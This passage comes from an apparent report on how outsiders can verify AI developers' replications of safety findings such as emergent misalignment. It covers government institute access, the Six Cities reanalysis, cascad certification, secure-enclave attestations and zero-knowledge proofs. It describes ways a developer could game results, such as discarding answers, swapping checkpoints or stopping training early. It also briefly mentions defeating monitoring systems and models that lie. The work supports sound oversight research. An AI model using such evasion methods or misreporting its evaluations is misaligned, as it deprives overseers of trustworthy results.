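The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, CAISI has signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. It had already run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers give it versions with weaker safeguards, and the new agreements also allow classified testing. Government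 testers can draw on secret intelligence about real attackers, which private evaluators usually can't, but the public may then learn little about how the testers reached their conclusions.

The standard American testers apply can also be secret. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but did not release it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

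AISI mostly tests American companies' models, so its access also depends on the US government. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. A UK government spokesperson pointed out that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier.

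Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US officials had tested them. A US official said this was because the companies are American (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By 12 October the US had reversed the policy. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was very confident that testing would continue, but said the country had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

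The interruption lasted only weeks, but it could have stopped a replication halfway. If AISI had promised a result on Mythos 5.1 by the end of September and published nothing, outsiders could not have learned anything about the model from the missing result. An institute should therefore announce when it loses access and, if it can, explain why.

### Legal power in the European Union

The European Commission doesn't have to rely on goodwill. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Four articles of the Act matter most here:

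- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.
- Article 93 lets it ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Article 101 lets it fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access for an evaluation is one of the grounds.

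Under Article 92, the Commission could in principle appoint outside researchers to test their own finding on a closed model. But it can order an evaluation only to check a developer's compliance when the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. Emergent misalignment, for example, might qualify as a systemic risk if it made a widely used model dangerous. The Act also excludes research and testing on models before they reach the market, so the Commission would probably struggle to get access to an unreleased checkpoint. The Act's confidentiality rules could keep much of the evidence from the public.

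The Commission did not appear to have published any evaluation under Article 92 by early December 2026. The FDA's record with clinical trials is a reason for caution, since its power to fine sponsors did little to improve reporting while the agency did not use it.

Forcing developers to give access could also make them less helpful. AISI wants developers' staff to explain how to get the best out of a model, but a company acting under a legal order might supply only the model. In August, Narayan defended the UK's voluntary system but did not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). A legal right to access, used only when cooperation fails, would probably work better than a purely voluntary or purely compulsory system.

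### A role that no institute has filled

There appears to be no record of an institute witnessing a developer's replication of an outside finding. The titles and summaries of AISI's blog posts from February 2024 to October 2026 mention no such arrangement. The most similar projects are AISI's study of corrupted training data with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, and its attempts to defeat the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally.

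Witnessing should be easier to arrange than testing, because the developer would not have to let anyone else fine-tune its model. Suppose a developer is about to repeat the emergent misalignment experiment. AISI could agree on the plan with the developer and the outside researchers, and write test questions that nobody at the company had seen. Its staff could then be on site for the few days of training, and leave with copies of the logs and all the model's answers. AISI already plans its tests in advance and handles commercial secrets, so it would need few new skills.

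Publication would be harder to arrange. AISI gives each developer and each pre-release test a code name, and only staff on a named list can see the details. An institute acting as a witness can't work this way, because its statement is useful only if the public knows which model and experiment it covers. The agreement should let the institute name both before the work begins, give a date for the result, and publish its own account whatever the outcome.

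A government could still order its institute to keep quiet, perhaps to avoid a dispute with an ally or to protect a national company. Two institutes from different countries would be harder to silence, and AISI and CAISI have already tested models together. But given the events of September, AISI may not always be able to resist pressure from Washington. The outside researchers should therefore keep their own copy of the plan and be free to tell the public if no result appears.

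## Third parties that rerun confidential studies: the Six Cities air pollution data and cascad

A government institute that tests a closed model usually collects its own results. A third party can instead take the confidential data and code behind a finished study and check whether they produce the published numbers. A team of Canadian scientists did this in the late 1990s to help settle a dispute over American air pollution rules. A French agency now does it for economists within about a month.

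### The fight over the Six Cities data

In 1993 Dockery and colleagues published the Harvard Six Cities Study, which had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After allowing for smoking and other differences, they found that people in the most polluted city died at 1.26 times the rate of people in the least polluted one. They linked the extra deaths to fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across. Another study, which used American Cancer Society records on 552,138 people, found a ratio of 1.17.

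In 1997 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied partly on these two studies to set new limits on fine particles. Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists then demanded the original data, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000). Critics suspected that the researchers had not fully allowed for smoking or lack of exercise, or had measured pollution for too few years. Some also argued that the public should have access to any federally funded data. But the researchers had promised participants confidentiality.

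Under pressure from the EPA, Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute in April 1997 to organise an independent reanalysis, and the American Cancer Society later joined in. The institute, a non-profit, typically got half its money from the EPA and half from 28 companies that made or sold motor vehicles and engines, so neither side could easily claim that the other had bought the result.

The institute also put two scientists who had published doubts about the evidence, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, on the nine-member panel that oversaw the work. An advisory board included people from General Motors, Mobil, the EPA and the American Lung Association. Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis, and the panel weighed their ties to the original researchers and to campaigns for or against the new limits. It chose a group led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

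Everyone involved signed an access agreement in March 1998. Harvard and the American Cancer Society kept ownership of their data. Krewski's team had to work in a dedicated secure computing facility and return or destroy its copies. The original researchers answered questions and could publish comments alongside the results, but they took no part in the new analyses. The institute promised to describe all methods and results publicly, and it presented the analysis plan for public comment before the work was finished.

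### What the reanalysis found

Krewski, Burnett and colleagues first checked the data and tried to reproduce the published results. They then tested whether other reasonable analyses would change those results.

For each study, auditors compared random samples of 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates with the data the researchers had analysed. They found few discrepancies in most of the records, but they also found programming errors. One had removed about 1% of the time that Six Cities participants spent under observation, with the largest losses in two of the less polluted cities. In the American Cancer Society study, errors had left out 7,706 women who used to smoke and 5,421 women's deaths. Putting them back slightly raised the estimated risk from pollution.

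The auditors could not check everything. Harvard's original database of pollution measurements no longer existed, so they used a reconstructed file. The American Cancer Society study had no raw pollution records, so Krewski's team built a new set from EPA databases and got much the same results.

The Health Effects Institute reports a reproduced ratio of 1.28 for the Six Cities Study, compared with 1.26 in the original, and 1.18 for the other study, compared with 1.17. These differences are far too small to matter to the dispute.

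The alternative analyses were more informative. Adding variables such as marital status and better measures of exposure to dust and fumes at work made little difference. When the team let pollution levels vary over the years, as they actually had, the Six Cities ratio fell from 1.32 to 1.16 in one type of model, though the effect remained statistically significant. In the larger study, the ratio was 1.35 for people who had not finished high school but only 1.06 for those with more than a high school education. The link with fine particles also weakened when the team allowed for sulphur dioxide, a gas that often accompanies them.

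### What it settled

After the reanalysis, it was hard to argue that Harvard had miscalculated or that the result depended on one convenient choice of variables. The second point matters because neither study had a formal protocol that the auditors could consult, so they couldn't tell what the researchers had originally planned. But they could show that many other plans would have led to a similar conclusion.

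The reanalysis did not prove that fine particles cause the deaths. Krewski's team thought several pollutants might contribute to them, and the institute's reviewers added that no single study of this type can establish a cause.

The reanalysis also didn't end the demand for the data. The EPA had relied on the study in 1997, but Harvard Magazine's 25-year retrospective, *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*, lists both the agency and Congress among those who attacked it as "secret science". A third party can check confidential data on the public's behalf, but that doesn't help people who distrust the third party. Some opponents probably also cared more about the cost of the rules than about the statistics, and no reanalysis could have satisfied them.

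### A certificate within a month

The Six Cities reanalysis took more than three years from Harvard's request to the final report, which is far too long to repeat for every study that uses confidential data. *Certify reproducibility with confidential data* (Pérignon, Gadouche and colleagues, 2019) proposed a faster routine in which a trusted third party reruns the analysis and certifies the result.

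That third party is cascad, the Certification Agency for Scientific Code and Data, which the French professors Christophe Pérignon and Christophe Hurlin founded in 2019. It works with CASD, a French public data centre where approved researchers can analyse confidential records on things like tax and health without taking them away. CASD's *Reproducibility Certification* sets out the procedure:

1. The researcher sends cascad the paper, the code, and a file listing the datasets, the software and the exact versions used.
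2. CASD sets up a temporary virtual machine, separate from the one the researcher used, and puts the code and a copy of the same confidential data on it.
3. A cascad reviewer, accredited by France's committee on statistical confidentiality, runs the code there.
4. The reviewer compares the new tables and figures with those in the paper and sends the researcher a certificate.

CASD allows four weeks at most. cascad charges €500, and CASD pays for the first secure environment on each project but charges €2,000 for each later one. *Increasing Trust in Research with Third-Party Reproducibility Certification* says that CASD and cascad seal and archive the environment, including the data and code, so someone could go back to it in a dispute. CASD reports that the two have completed more than 30 certifications of this kind.

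The certificate carries a grade, and the best is RRR, for "perfectly reproducible". The *Reproducibility Certificate* (2021) from cascad gave this grade to a finance paper after one script regenerated all 18 tables and five figures checked. That paper did not use CASD's confidential data. The accompanying report shows each original table and figure next to its reproduction and lists major and minor concerns separately, so a reader doesn't have to rely on the grade alone.

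A researcher who commissions a check and gets a bad grade can choose not to disclose it. When a journal commissions the check, the report goes to its editor, who decides whether to publish the paper. Pérignon, in *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility* (2024), counts about 80 such checks for economics journals. A developer's replication should follow the journal model, with the report going to someone other than the developer.

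### How often results reproduce

Checks like these are worth doing because honest researchers often fail them. In an experiment described in *Computational Reproducibility in Finance* (Pérignon, Akmansoy and colleagues, 2024), 168 teams answered the same six questions about the same 720 million financial transactions. When cascad reran their code, the code produced exactly the same results only 52% of the time. Teams with better coding skills did better, and failures were more common on more technical questions.

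Menkveld (2023), in *Reproducible Science*, puts the failure rate in the same experiment lower, at 29.1%, and at 30.3% for papers that cascad checked for economics journals. Menkveld does not define failure, but presumably uses a less strict standard that allows small discrepancies.

Reproduction rates are higher still for journals that require shared data and code. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) reproduced over 85% of the claims in 110 recent articles from such journals. When the researchers reanalysed the same data using other reasonable methods, 72% of the statistically significant results stayed significant and in the same direction.

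Success is less common when researchers collect new data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) repeated studies behind 274 published claims and found a significant effect in the original direction for 151, or 55%. The two projects covered different fields and years, so the gap between 85% and 55% is only a rough guide to how much harder it is to confirm a finding with new data.

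Air pollution research shows why both tests are needed. Krewski's team could have reproduced the Six Cities ratio perfectly even if those six cities had been unusual. Later studies could test that. Following the Six Cities participants until 1998 gave a ratio of 1.16 for each extra 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, according to *Long-term particulate matter exposure and mortality*. The original result works out at

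1.26^(10/18.6) ≈ 1.13

on the same scale, because the most and least polluted cities differed by 18.6 micrograms. But a separate study of male health professionals, *Particulate Matter Exposures, Mortality, and Cardiovascular Disease in the Health Professionals Follow-up Study*, found essentially no association. Nobody could have learned that by rerunning Harvard's code.

### From a rerun to a fresh experiment on a closed model

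Suppose a developer fine-tunes its closed model on insecure code, collects 1,000 answers and reports that 4% are misaligned. Its analysis code has discarded 200 answers for being too long, and 32 of the remaining 800 are misaligned. A third party that reruns the analysis code will also get 4%, because it will discard the same 200 answers. An auditor who compares the raw answers with the final count, as the Six Cities auditors did with questionnaires, would notice that 200 are missing. If 68 of those are misaligned, the true rate is 100 in 1,000, or 10%.

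So a third party should check the raw answers as well as rerun the code. It can also go further than cascad. A fresh air pollution study takes years and thousands of new volunteers, but a fresh fine-tuning run may take only days. Once a third party has access to the model, it could do any of the following:

| What the third party does | What it could discover | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
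| Grades the stored answers again | Mistakes in grading or arithmetic | Answers that the developer deleted or made up |
| Puts the same questions to the stored checkpoint | Stored answers that this checkpoint is unlikely to have given | A training run that was unusual by luck |
| Trains the model again with new random seeds | A result that depends on one lucky run | A training method too weak to produce the effect |
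| Changes the training settings and writes new questions | A result that depends on the developer's choices | Behaviour in conditions that nobody tested |

Everyone should agree beforehand on what counts as a match. Regrading the stored answers with ordinary code should give the same figure the developer got, but a model that picks its words partly at random will answer differently each time. If 4% of 500 independent answers were misaligned in the developer's test, a second sample with 5% would be consistent with that result and one with 9% would not. Results will vary more across new training runs, so the third party would need several runs before accusing anyone of an error.

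### What an equivalent for AI would need

No organisation appears to offer this service for AI developers' replications yet. The most important requirement is a body that both sides accept. In the Six Cities dispute, industry doubted the academics who held the data, but the Health Effects Institute's approach would work just as well when academics doubt a company that holds the model. Developers and a government or charity could each pay half the costs into a common fund, and a panel including at least one known critic of the developer could choose the reviewers. The developer and the outside researchers who made the original finding could comment on the report, but neither should be able to change it.

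The developer would also have to agree. Harvard agreed when the EPA was already relying on its study and urging it to share the data. Journals can apply similar pressure. In 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of chloroquine and deaths from COVID-19, and independent reviewers then asked Surgisphere, the company that held the data, for the full dataset. Surgisphere refused, and two weeks after the paper appeared, its authors asked the journal to retract it. The disclosure rules that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose for NeurIPS would put similar pressure on AI developers.

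The reviewers then need the developer's code and logs. These should include the training data, every answer, the grader's verdicts and a list of all the runs, and the developer should save them during the experiment. The Six Cities auditors had to work around a lost database, and AI records could disappear faster. If another company's model graded the answers and the company has since withdrawn it, nobody can repeat the grading exactly. Even with all the files, Pérignon finds that rebuilding the author's computing environment is among the most time-consuming parts of a check. The TRACE (Transparency Certified) framework would have organisations sign a record of the files, software and steps used in a run, so that others could inspect the process without repeating it.

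Finally, the reviewers need computing power on the developer's premises, since the developer won't let the model leave. The agreement should fix the amount in advance and reserve some for tests the reviewers haven't disclosed. *Reproducibility With Confidential Data* (2023) describes a less intrusive arrangement at Portugal's central bank. Outside researchers write their code using deliberately altered data, and the bank's staff run it on the real data. Outsiders could similarly write and test their code on an open-weight model and have the developer run it on the closed one, though they wouldn't control that run.

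The researchers whose work cascad checks in France do not control the data centre, so it would be hard for them to swap the data before the reviewer arrives. But an AI developer does the research and also controls the data centre, so even reviewers who work on site would need something like secure hardware to be sure they had the right checkpoint.

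## Secure hardware that proves which model was tested

A reviewer at a developer's offices can read a checkpoint's hash off a screen, but the developer's own computer calculated it. A secure chip instead uses a key that the developer doesn't have to sign a statement of what it ran. In 2025, researchers at Cambridge worked out how to use such chips for safety tests of language models, and in August 2026 Google announced that outsiders had tested a closed Gemini model on them. The technique could settle which model a developer tested, but it helps much less with the other points of trust.

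### Hashes, enclaves and attestations

A cryptographic hash is a fixed-length number that a public formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, produces a 256-bit hash whether the file holds one sentence or a trillion parameters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single parameter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a file from its hash or to find two files with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a closed checkpoint without revealing its parameters, and can't later pass off another checkpoint as the same one. But the developer could still publish the hash of one checkpoint and test another.

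A secure enclave can rule out that kind of swap. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains how one works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to derive a private key, which it uses to sign messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes certificates confirming that the public keys belong to its chips. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so the people running the machine can't read it.

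The system hashes each layer of software as the enclave loads it, and the chip signs the hashes to produce an attestation. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, says an outsider should check that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that the hashes match software the outsider trusts. The outsider should also check that the attestation includes a random number they have just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation.

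A matching hash is of little use unless outsiders know what the software does. Trask and colleagues recommend reproducible builds, in which anyone can compile the public source code and get an identical file with the same hash. If an operator substituted another program, a single person could expose the substitution by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch.

Outsiders still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and check that the attestation covers everything important. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system for running AI in enclaves, it found 28 issues, eight of them severe. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the system loaded some configuration files after taking the hashes. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those files to run other code without changing the attestation.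 A model's parameters can cause the same problem, because they often arrive after the enclave has started. The enclave's software has to hash them too, or the attestation won't show which model ran.

### Attestable Audits, step by step

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for a developer that won't reveal its model and an auditor that won't reveal its test. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and the questions. After that:

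1. The enclave starts from public software, creates a pair of keys, and publishes an attestation that includes the public key.
2. The developer checks the attestation, encrypts the model so that only this enclave can read it, and uploads it.
3. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
4. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements.
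5. The enclave releases one overall result. It also publishes an attestation that ties this result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions.

If the model is too big to test in the enclave, the design also lets an enclave compress it first and sign a statement linking the hashes of the original and compressed versions. After the test, the developer can serve the model to customers from another enclave. Each reply then comes with an attestation that names the model, the prompt, the reply and the test result.

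Schnabl and colleagues set six security goals:

| Goal | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The attestation includes hashes of the model's parameters and code |
| Audit verifiability | The result belongs to an approved version of the test |
| Confidentiality | The auditor can't see the parameters, and the developer can't see the questions |
| Transparency | Anyone can inspect the enclave's software and the published hashes |
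| Statelessness | Nothing from one user's session remains for the next |
| Output verifiability | Customers can confirm that a reply came from the tested model |

The threat model includes attackers who can intercept, alter or forge messages between the parties. Others may have physical or administrator access to the machine, and could copy its memory, return it to an earlier state, or infer secrets from side effects of the computation. The design is not meant to stop someone from shutting the service down.

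An attacker with access to the machine is the more relevant threat for an internal replication, since a developer that hosts the enclave would have that access. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves, including one that gives the chip false information about where its memory is. Because the attestation identifies the enclave's software, outsiders can reject versions with known flaws. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the test on several manufacturers' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. But each extra enclave is another place the model or the questions could leak from.

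### What the prototype cost

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. It used Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs language models. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summaries and toxic conversations. They compared it with the same compressed model outside an enclave and with a 16-bit version on a GPU:

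| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 processor cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| General knowledge questions right | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The prices in the paper's table make the enclave about 48 times as expensive as a GPU. The paper reports 21.7 times, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave itself roughly doubled the price, and the lack of a GPU accounts for most of the rest.

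Even at that price, a small safety test is affordable. Generating 500 answers of 300 tokens each would cost $8.70 and take about 23 hours, compared with 18 cents and 12 minutes on the GPU. Some newer GPUs support enclaves themselves, which removes most of the difference. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown on Nvidia's H100 at less than 5%.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined, a non-profit, develops PySyft, open-source software that lets organisations run joint computations on data they keep secret from each other. In 2024 it tested the software on an H100 enclave with Anthropic and the UK's AISI. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the test used no real secrets. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's closed models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's confidential questions.

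Each side could write code against a fake copy of the other's material, and both had to approve the code before it ran. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) adds that Anthropic had access to AISI's test code but not its questions, and that the enclave certified that it had run only approved code. Agreeing on and running the computation took 28 minutes, even with everyone on a call, but the data transfer and computation took only 71 seconds of that.

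The first test with real secrets came two years later. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outsiders had tested one of Google's closed models, which Trask and colleagues identify as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a research institute that specialises in AI auditing, used questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers from a reserve that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see Gemini's parameters, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

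This secrecy was the main purpose of the pilot. Trask and colleagues cite evidence that benchmark questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models. Their report describes the set-up but doesn't include Gemini's score.

The pilot gave weaker protection against a developer that swaps models. An enclave's guarantee normally depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not colluding. In the pilot, Google had built the model and ran the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build uses private signing keys.

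Some of Google's code stayed hidden too. PySyft lets each side conceal parts of its code if the enclave confirms that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. Removing Google's secret functions from Gemini's code would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI agreed to run code it could not fully inspect. The main danger in Google's pilot was that this code might copy the questions, but in a replication, hidden code might also change the answers. A developer could reduce these risks by renting the enclave from another company and letting a third party verify the attestations.

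Each pilot also used a single GPU. An H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 40 billion parameters at two bytes each, so a model with a trillion parameters would need at least 25 H100s. Trask and colleagues say their next step is enclaves that span many GPUs. The 2024 report warns that the timing of messages between those GPUs could reveal secrets about the model.

### Fine-tuning inside the enclave

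Nobody trained a model in these pilots, but a replication of emergent misalignment begins with training. Schnabl and colleagues note that their preparation step could include fine-tuning. The enclave would then sign two statements. For the invented Model X, they might look like this:

| Statement | What the enclave hashes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Launch checkpoint of Model X, training code and settings, 6,000 examples of insecure code | Fine-tuned checkpoint with hash b71… |
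| Test | Checkpoint b71…, test code, 100 secret questions | 4% of answers misaligned |

Outsiders could match the hash b71… across the two statements and see that the 4% figure came from the launch checkpoint and the agreed training data. As long as the enclave is secure, the developer can't secretly substitute another model or milder examples.

The positive control would also become more convincing. The enclave could run the same procedure on an open-weight model, and the attestations would show that the same code tested both models.

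In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) call access "de facto white-box" when it lets outsiders run any process on a model without copying its parameters. An enclave could provide something close to this. Tlaie and Farrell would combine it with physical and legal safeguards.

Running an outside body's secret questions in an enclave would also be better than sending them to the developer. The attestation identifies the checkpoint that answered, and the developer never sees the questions, so the outside body can reuse them.

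The enclave in *Attestable Audits* releases only an overall result, which would need to change because a percentage alone can hide discarded answers or poor grading. In Google's pilot, AVERI decrypted the answers and its own staff graded them. A replication should do the same, and the attestation should include a hash of the full set of answers.

### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

Outsiders could avoid relying on a chip manufacturer if the developer supplied a zero-knowledge proof. The developer first publishes a commitment, which works much like a hash of its model. It then runs the model on a prompt and computes a proof of the reply. The proof is a file the developer could not feasibly have produced unless the committed model gave that reply. Anyone can check the proof by calculation, without learning the model's parameters.

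The computation needed for such proofs has fallen quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters prohibitively expensive. Two systems released that November handle models of this size or larger. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces one of them, FlashProve. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents the other and compares the two. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports FlashProve's overhead.

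| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, of which about 16 billion are active for each token |
| Speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or 44 per second | About 111 tokens per second |
| Cost compared with just running the model | 41 to 50 times | 70 to 95 times |
| Size of a proof | About 135 megabytes | About 19 megabytes |
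| Hides the parameters | No | Yes |
| What a proof covers by default | The whole reply | One token |

Solberg puts the price of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. At that rate, proofs for 500 answers would cost at most $32, which is very little to spend on supporting an important safety claim.

However, neither system is ready for a replication on a closed model. Each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the parameters, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model. FlashProve hides the parameters, but by default it checks only that one token was the model's most probable one. It can check every token of a reply by a looser standard, but it can't check random sampling, which the registration for Model X requires.

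Both systems' proofs also apply only to a modified model. Ordinary computer arithmetic gives slightly different results depending on the hardware and on how many requests run together, so both use a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chooses the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. A developer would have to show that the modified model misbehaves about as often as the original. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes an attempt to prove replies from unmodified production systems, but one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU.

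Training is harder to prove because it takes far more computation than a single reply. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to training for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Proving a challenge of 512 tokens took 16 to 131 seconds, and committing to the parameters took roughly another two minutes for every billion of them. The 6,000 examples in a fine-tuning run contain far more than 512 tokens, so for now an enclave is the more practical way to cover a whole replication.

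### Spotting a swapped answer without an attestation

Without an attestation or a proof, an auditor must judge from other evidence whether an answer is genuine. Goyal and colleagues measured how well auditors can do this in their experiment with substituted answers. Each of the 1,500 small classifiers took five numbers and answered yes or no. To make a swap hard to spot, the simulated developer found a similar query that the classifier answered the opposite way with about the same confidence, and reported that answer instead.

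The auditor learned from about 1,050 of the classifiers, and Goyal and colleagues tested it on about 240 that it had never seen. Its score is the chance that it rates a swapped answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Adding up the average gains they report at each level of access gives:

| What the auditor could see | Average score |
|---|---|
| Only the yes or no | 0.50 |
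| Also the raw number behind the answer | about 0.58 |
| Also the layer of the network nearest the output | about 0.64 |
| Also the middle layer | about 0.64 |
| Also the layer nearest the input | about 0.69 |

An auditor that saw only yes-or-no outputs did no better than chance, regardless of its size or how many queries it made. With deeper access, more queries helped, up to about 100 per classifier. The averages include auditors with very little data, so well-equipped ones did better than 0.69. But deep access mostly improved the auditor's guess, while an attestation that identifies the prompt and the reply would make guessing unnecessary.

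These classifiers are a poor stand-in for a large language model. Each has fewer than 900 parameters and answers only yes or no, which doesn't reveal what the question was. Because a language model's reply usually makes the question obvious, a dishonest developer would be more likely to swap the model than the question. Goyal and colleagues did not test swapping the model.

The general lesson that outputs alone are weak evidence when someone has chosen them to look plausible probably carries over, but the value of each layer may not. When Goyal and colleagues had auditors detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, almost all the benefit of internal access came from the layer nearest the output. With full access, the auditors scored 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on new types.

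### What an attestation leaves unproved

Even a genuine attestation can reveal little about the product outsiders use, because customers may get a different checkpoint from the one tested in the enclave, or the same one with different filters and hidden instructions. Schnabl and colleagues propose serving customers from enclaves, which would solve this, but a company with millions of users might have to rebuild much of its infrastructure. It would be cheaper for the developer to publish the hash of every release on launch day and let an embedded evaluator or a government institute check it against the production servers at random times. The enclave should also hash the filters and hidden instructions. Readers could then use a dated list of later changes to see when the result no longer describes the product.

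An enclave will also run a bad experiment exactly as written. Bicakci notes that an attestation can't certify that the model "made a good decision", and it can't certify that the test was well designed either. A developer that stops training at step 8, before misalignment appears, gets a correctly signed null result. Outside researchers therefore need to agree on the plan beforehand, and the positive control has to work. Enclaves make methodology review more useful, because reviewers can use the hash to confirm that the developer ran the code they approved.

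A single attestation also doesn't show whether the developer discarded earlier runs. The procedure in *Attestable Audits* helps somewhat, because each enclave publishes an attestation when it starts, before anyone has loaded a model. If a public log shows ten starts and one result, outsiders can ask about the other nine. However, the opening attestation doesn't identify the model or the test, and some runs will have crashed.

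The auditor can keep a better count of test runs, because nobody can run the secret questions until the auditor uploads them. If the auditor uploads them once for each registered run and publishes the number of uploads, the developer can't keep rerunning the test to get a result it likes. The developer can still practise on similar questions using its ordinary computers, which produce no attestations, so outsiders would need its run logs or interviews with its staff to find out whether it had.
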